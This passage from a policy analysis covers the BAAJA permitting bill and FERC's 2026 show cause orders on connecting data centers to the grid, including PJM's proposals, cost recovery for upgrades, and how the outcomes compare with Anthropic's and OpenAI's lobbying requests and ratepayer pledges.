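Anthropic's plan would take the zoning decision away from local governments and shorten the federal review that replaces it. Residents who oppose a data center on federal land would therefore lose their vote on zoning and have less time to influence the review. BAAJA narrows their options further by barring groups that miss the comment period from suing. OpenAI's request on water certifications could also weaken one of the states' strongest means of stopping a federally approved project.

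These objections delayed BAAJA only briefly in the Senate. Oregon's senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, held up a key vote on November 18 in a dispute over keeping data centers off public lands, according to a conservation group's statement, *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (Groetzinger, 2026). The Senate passed the bill the next day. In *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway' to the AI Data Center* (Chow, 2026), environmental groups said the bill would help developers build gas-powered data centers. Several tribal groups also opposed it.

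House Democratic leaders said the bill "guts the National Environmental Policy Act" and "eliminates judicial review", CBS News reported in *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. The second charge is overstated, because opponents can still sue within 150 days, but courts cannot cancel an approval and so have much less power to stop a project. Forty-six House Democrats voted for the bill. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports that even some environmental groups that fought the bill considered its transmission reforms vital to US climate goals.

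The companies' 2025 proposals addressed some of this. Anthropic wanted the government to choose sites where construction would do little harm to nearby communities. It warned about China's speed but rejected China's approach to permitting. Lehane promised jobs and said OpenAI aimed to be a "net contributor" to the regions where it builds, by adding power capacity and reducing its draw at peak times. Careful siting and new capacity could reduce the harm a data center does to its neighbors, but neither would give residents the right to refuse one.

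## The federal proceedings on connecting large loads, and who pays

A data center that has all its permits still has to wait for a grid connection, and in 2025 no federal rule covered how long that could take or who should pay for the upgrades. DOE proposed one on October 23, 2025. FERC decided to press the grid operators for new terms instead, and in early December 2026 most of those terms were still proposals.

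### From DOE's proposal to FERC's orders

DOE set out fourteen principles for connecting loads above 20 MW, and FERC asked the public about the main ones. It asked whether loads that agree to curtail should get faster studies, perhaps within 60 days. It also asked whether large loads should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, and whether they should get credits that return the money over time. If a data center gets its money back through credits, it has only lent the money, and other customers end up sharing the cost.

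OpenAI welcomed the proposal four days later, in the same letter that asked for 100 GW a year. It filed comments with FERC on December 5, during the reply round. In those comments, OpenAI (2025) supported the proposal in general terms and asked for faster, more predictable connections that accommodate flexible loads and on-site generation. It took no position on the 20 MW threshold, the 60-day studies or full payment for upgrades.

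The Secretary of Energy had asked for final action by April 30, 2026. Two weeks before that date, FERC (2026) announced that it would act by June, and noted that its staff had reviewed more than 3,500 pages of comments. On June 18 it issued six show cause orders, one to each grid operator under its authority, but did not issue a national rule.

### FERC's terms for PJM

The order to PJM shows what FERC wanted. PJM had forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW. FERC found, as a preliminary matter, that PJM's terms were probably unlawful because they had no clear provisions for loads of this kind. It suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer of at least 50 MW that connects at more than 69 kilovolts. (FERC was already dealing with co-located loads in a separate PJM case.)

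FERC wanted PJM or its transmission owners to accept applications at any time and finish each study within 60 to 90 days. Applicants would pay a non-refundable fee, disclose any similar requests made elsewhere, and meet milestones or make payments that grow as the study advances. These conditions are meant to discourage developers from submitting the same project to several utilities. Fees alone probably won't do that, because they can be very small for a company planning a gigawatt-scale data center. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central US, charges a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for its first study.

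Each study would also have to consider alternative transmission technologies, such as advanced conductors and devices that redirect power to less crowded lines. If planners chose a conventional upgrade instead, they would have to explain why the alternative was infeasible or why it was neither cheaper nor faster. FERC stressed that it was not requiring anyone to install these technologies.

FERC made two main demands about costs. First, PJM would have to publish, in one searchable place, the large loads planned in each zone, the local network upgrades they require and the estimated cost of each upgrade. Second, the customer that takes transmission service for a data center, usually a utility, would have to sign a cost recovery agreement. The agreement would guarantee a minimum payment toward the transmission owner's costs, backed by financial security, even if the data center opens late,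 uses less power than planned or never opens.

FERC also asked PJM to offer flexible loads three services that it had already ordered for co-located ones:

- An interim service would let a data center connect before its network upgrades are finished, on condition that PJM can curtail it.
- A firm "contract demand" service would guarantee transmission up to a fixed number of megawatts.
- A non-firm version would also have a fixed limit, but PJM could interrupt it.

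For example, a 1 GW data center might reserve 700 MW of firm service and use the other 300 MW only when the grid has spare capacity. It would need equipment that keeps its draw within the limit. Commissioner Judy Chang supported exploring these services but warned that they would mean running the grid "tighter" than before and could cause unforeseen reliability problems.

Finally, FERC wanted a faster process for connecting power plants built to serve a nearby large load. If a plant is within about two substations of a data center and matches its output to the data center's hourly demand, the pair has little effect on the wider grid. Engineers can then study only the local effects, and the plant may need fewer grid upgrades. SPP already had such a process, which FERC approved in January 2026.

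### Why FERC stopped short of DOE's proposal

The June orders did not rule on DOE's claim that FERC has authority over the connection itself. In a concurrence, Chairman Laura Swett gave mostly practical reasons for choosing separate orders. Swett argued that the regions had already moved in different directions since October 2025 and that a national rule would take too long. FERC started work in 2021 on its 2023 rule for connecting power plants, and companies were still completing their compliance filings in June 2026. Swett also wanted the result to be "legally durable". A rule that tested the limits of federal authority would have invited a lawsuit from the states, though Swett did not make that argument explicitly.

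Commissioner Chang noted that FERC had not pursued the "broad assertion of jurisdictional authority" in DOE's proposal, and hoped this would reassure state regulators, whose association, NARUC, had objected to that assertion. Commissioner Lindsay See emphasized that states have expertise in local conditions, siting and retail rates, and that federal power extends only to matters the states do not regulate.

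The restraint may be temporary. Commissioner David LaCerte threatened to play "jurisdictional hardball" if the grid operators' answers were inadequate, and Swett left open the possibility of a later rule. Such a rule would matter most outside the six regions, which cover nearly two-thirds of the load under FERC-regulated rates. A utility elsewhere, including in most of the Southeast, can keep its existing terms unless it proposes new ones or FERC opens another case.

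### PJM's rejected plan and the November filings

PJM had meanwhile been working on its own plan to address the shortage of power plants. Large loads that brought enough new generation would get full service, and PJM could curtail the others first when supply ran short. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026, finding that the curtailment rules intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

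In June, FERC had encouraged flexible service for customers who are "willing and able" to limit their use of the grid. The PJM plan that FERC rejected was different because it would have applied to new data centers that lacked matching generation, whether or not they wanted to be flexible.

PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals on November 16, the first business day after the longest pause FERC had offered them. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five filings by November 19. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investor newsletter, later counted all six.

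Under its new Fast Energization process, PJM would study power plants and large loads together, and require proof of readiness and money earlier to remove speculative projects. PJM (2026) expects this to cut the study time from two years to one. The filing also includes new transmission services for large loads. Other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

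One year is a big improvement for a power plant but at least four times the 60 to 90 days that FERC suggested for studying a load. PJM can reasonably argue that a joint study avoids duplicate work and finds cheaper upgrades. But a data center that could have connected quickly may have to wait for a large group of plants. Miller (2026) made a similar objection in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, calling the plan a "mega queue" that would slow connections for both plants and customers. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members want those connections.

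If the usual 60 days' notice applies, FERC would make its first decisions in mid-January 2027, though it can suspend the new terms or ask for changes.

### Comparing the results with the companies' requests

Several of these measures resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for.

| Request | Company | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster connections for loads that can reduce their draw | OpenAI, and Anthropic more briefly | FERC asked for new services for flexible loads; it had not yet ruled on the November proposals |
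| Connecting loads early and curtailing them when the grid is full | OpenAI | FERC approved SPP's version in June but rejected PJM's plan in October |
| A rule requiring utilities to install grid-enhancing technologies | Anthropic | FERC asked for a duty to evaluate them, not to install them |
| New power plants connected in two or three years | Anthropic | FERC asked for faster studies of plants near large loads; PJM proposed to halve its study time |

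There is little evidence that either company caused these results. Anthropic published its report three months before DOE's proposal, but the report dealt mainly with connecting power plants, while the proposal dealt with connecting loads. FERC's list of commenters on the proposal includes OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, but not Anthropic.

OpenAI endorsed the proposal only after DOE had written it, and its short filing gave FERC few specifics. Other technology companies addressed particular problems, and FERC cited, for example, Microsoft on study delays and Google on studying plants and loads together. The terms for PJM also borrow heavily from SPP. FERC had opened its case on co-located loads in PJM in February 2025, five months before Anthropic's report. Anthropic and OpenAI may have added to the political pressure for faster connections, but many others were pushing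 for the same thing.

### The risk to other customers

A transmission owner adds the cost of a network upgrade to the total it collects from its customers each year. If a data center uses less power than planned, the owner collects less from it and more from everyone else. Other customers also pay more if the upgrade costs more than the data center pays in ordinary transmission charges.

Consumer advocates from Delaware and Pennsylvania told FERC that large loads were already making power in PJM less affordable and less reliable. Buckeye Power, an Ohio electric cooperative, wrote that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's zone, which includes northern Virginia, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel argued that households have a right to know which companies are asking for connections and how the costs could end up on their bills.

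States can protect households by charging large customers special rates, and more than half had approved such rates by June 2026, according to Commissioner David Rosner's concurrence. But while a Kansas rate can make a data center pay its own utility a minimum amount, the regional grid operator may also have planned lines across several states to meet that data center's demand. If the data center never opens, customers in all of those states may have to pay for the lines. Kansas's regulators made this point to FERC, and it is a good argument for a federal cost recovery agreement.

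The agreements would apply only to transmission, but a shortage of power plants also raises the price of the electricity itself. In October 2026, DOE urged PJM to track whether each large project opens on time, shrinks or is canceled, so that the customers whose demand requires new generation can pay for it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

### The evidence on prices

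OpenAI told FERC that data centers "already result in lower prices in many areas where they operate." It cited a Lawrence Berkeley analysis that found rising demand in a state had tended to lower its average retail electricity price in the years up to 2024.

The second claim does not follow from the first. The Berkeley finding covers all growth in demand, including from factories and homes, and describes a tendency across states. It does not isolate data centers or show what happened to the households near them. OpenAI's footnote doesn't support the second claim either, because it cites the laboratory's 2024 report on data centers' energy use, not a study of retail prices.

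The finding is plausible because much of an electricity bill pays for plants and lines that cost about the same however much power people use, so a new customer can lower the average price by sharing those costs. This works best while the grid has spare capacity. If a new customer requires expensive new plants and lines, or competes for scarce power before anyone can build them, prices can rise for everyone.

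PJM appears to have reached that stage. FERC wrote in its June order that large loads seemed to be arriving faster than new generation, which raised costs for ratepayers. PJM stated in November 2026 that a continuing shortfall in new generation was driving up electricity prices. Neither statement measures how much of the increase comes from data centers, but both are newer than the Berkeley data and describe the country's largest power market. OpenAI's claim may still hold in regions with spare capacity, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if AI companies added tens of gigawatts of demand within a few years.

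### The companies' promises to pay

Anthropic made the more specific promise. In February 2026 it pledged to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the share that other customers would normally pay. It also promised to work on bringing enough new generation online to match its needs and, until then, to estimate and cover the price increases its demand caused. These commitments apply to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic said only that it was exploring ways to address its effect on prices. This exception is significant because Anthropic rents much of its computing power.

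In January 2026, OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy at its Stargate sites so that they would not raise local prices. Its FERC filing a month earlier was less clear. OpenAI committed at least $175 million to regional infrastructure around one planned site, but also asked for rules that align "cost responsibility with national infrastructure benefits", a phrase it did not explain. The most natural reading is that if the whole country benefits from AI data centers, the whole country should share some of the cost of connecting them. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise, and it is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's offer to pay others' shares.

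In March 2026 the White House announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies committed to shield households from higher electricity prices caused by data centers. The first signers were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic was not among them. The pledge is voluntary, so what a company has to pay depends on its contract with the utility, the state's rates for large customers and any cost recovery agreement. Rosner presented FERC's agreements as a way to ensure data centers honor their commitments.

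Chang was more skeptical. The June concurrence supported FERC's own review of customer protection because voluntary commitments "may fall short of optimal protection". Chang also doubted that a guaranteed payment is enough if nobody compares it with the cost of serving the data center. Suppose network upgrades add $100 million a year to transmission costs and an agreement guarantees $60 million of that. Other customers are much better off than with no agreement, but they could still owe $40 million a year, even if the data center opens on time and uses all the power it requested.

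FERC's preliminary terms do not resolve this problem. They call for a minimum payment in line with the cost of the service but would base it on the megawatts requested, even though two data centers of the same size can need very different upgrades. FERC also kept its policy of spreading most upgrade costs across transmission customers. DOE had raised the possibility of making large loads pay in full, and Anthropic had volunteered to do so, but FERC's June orders would not require it.
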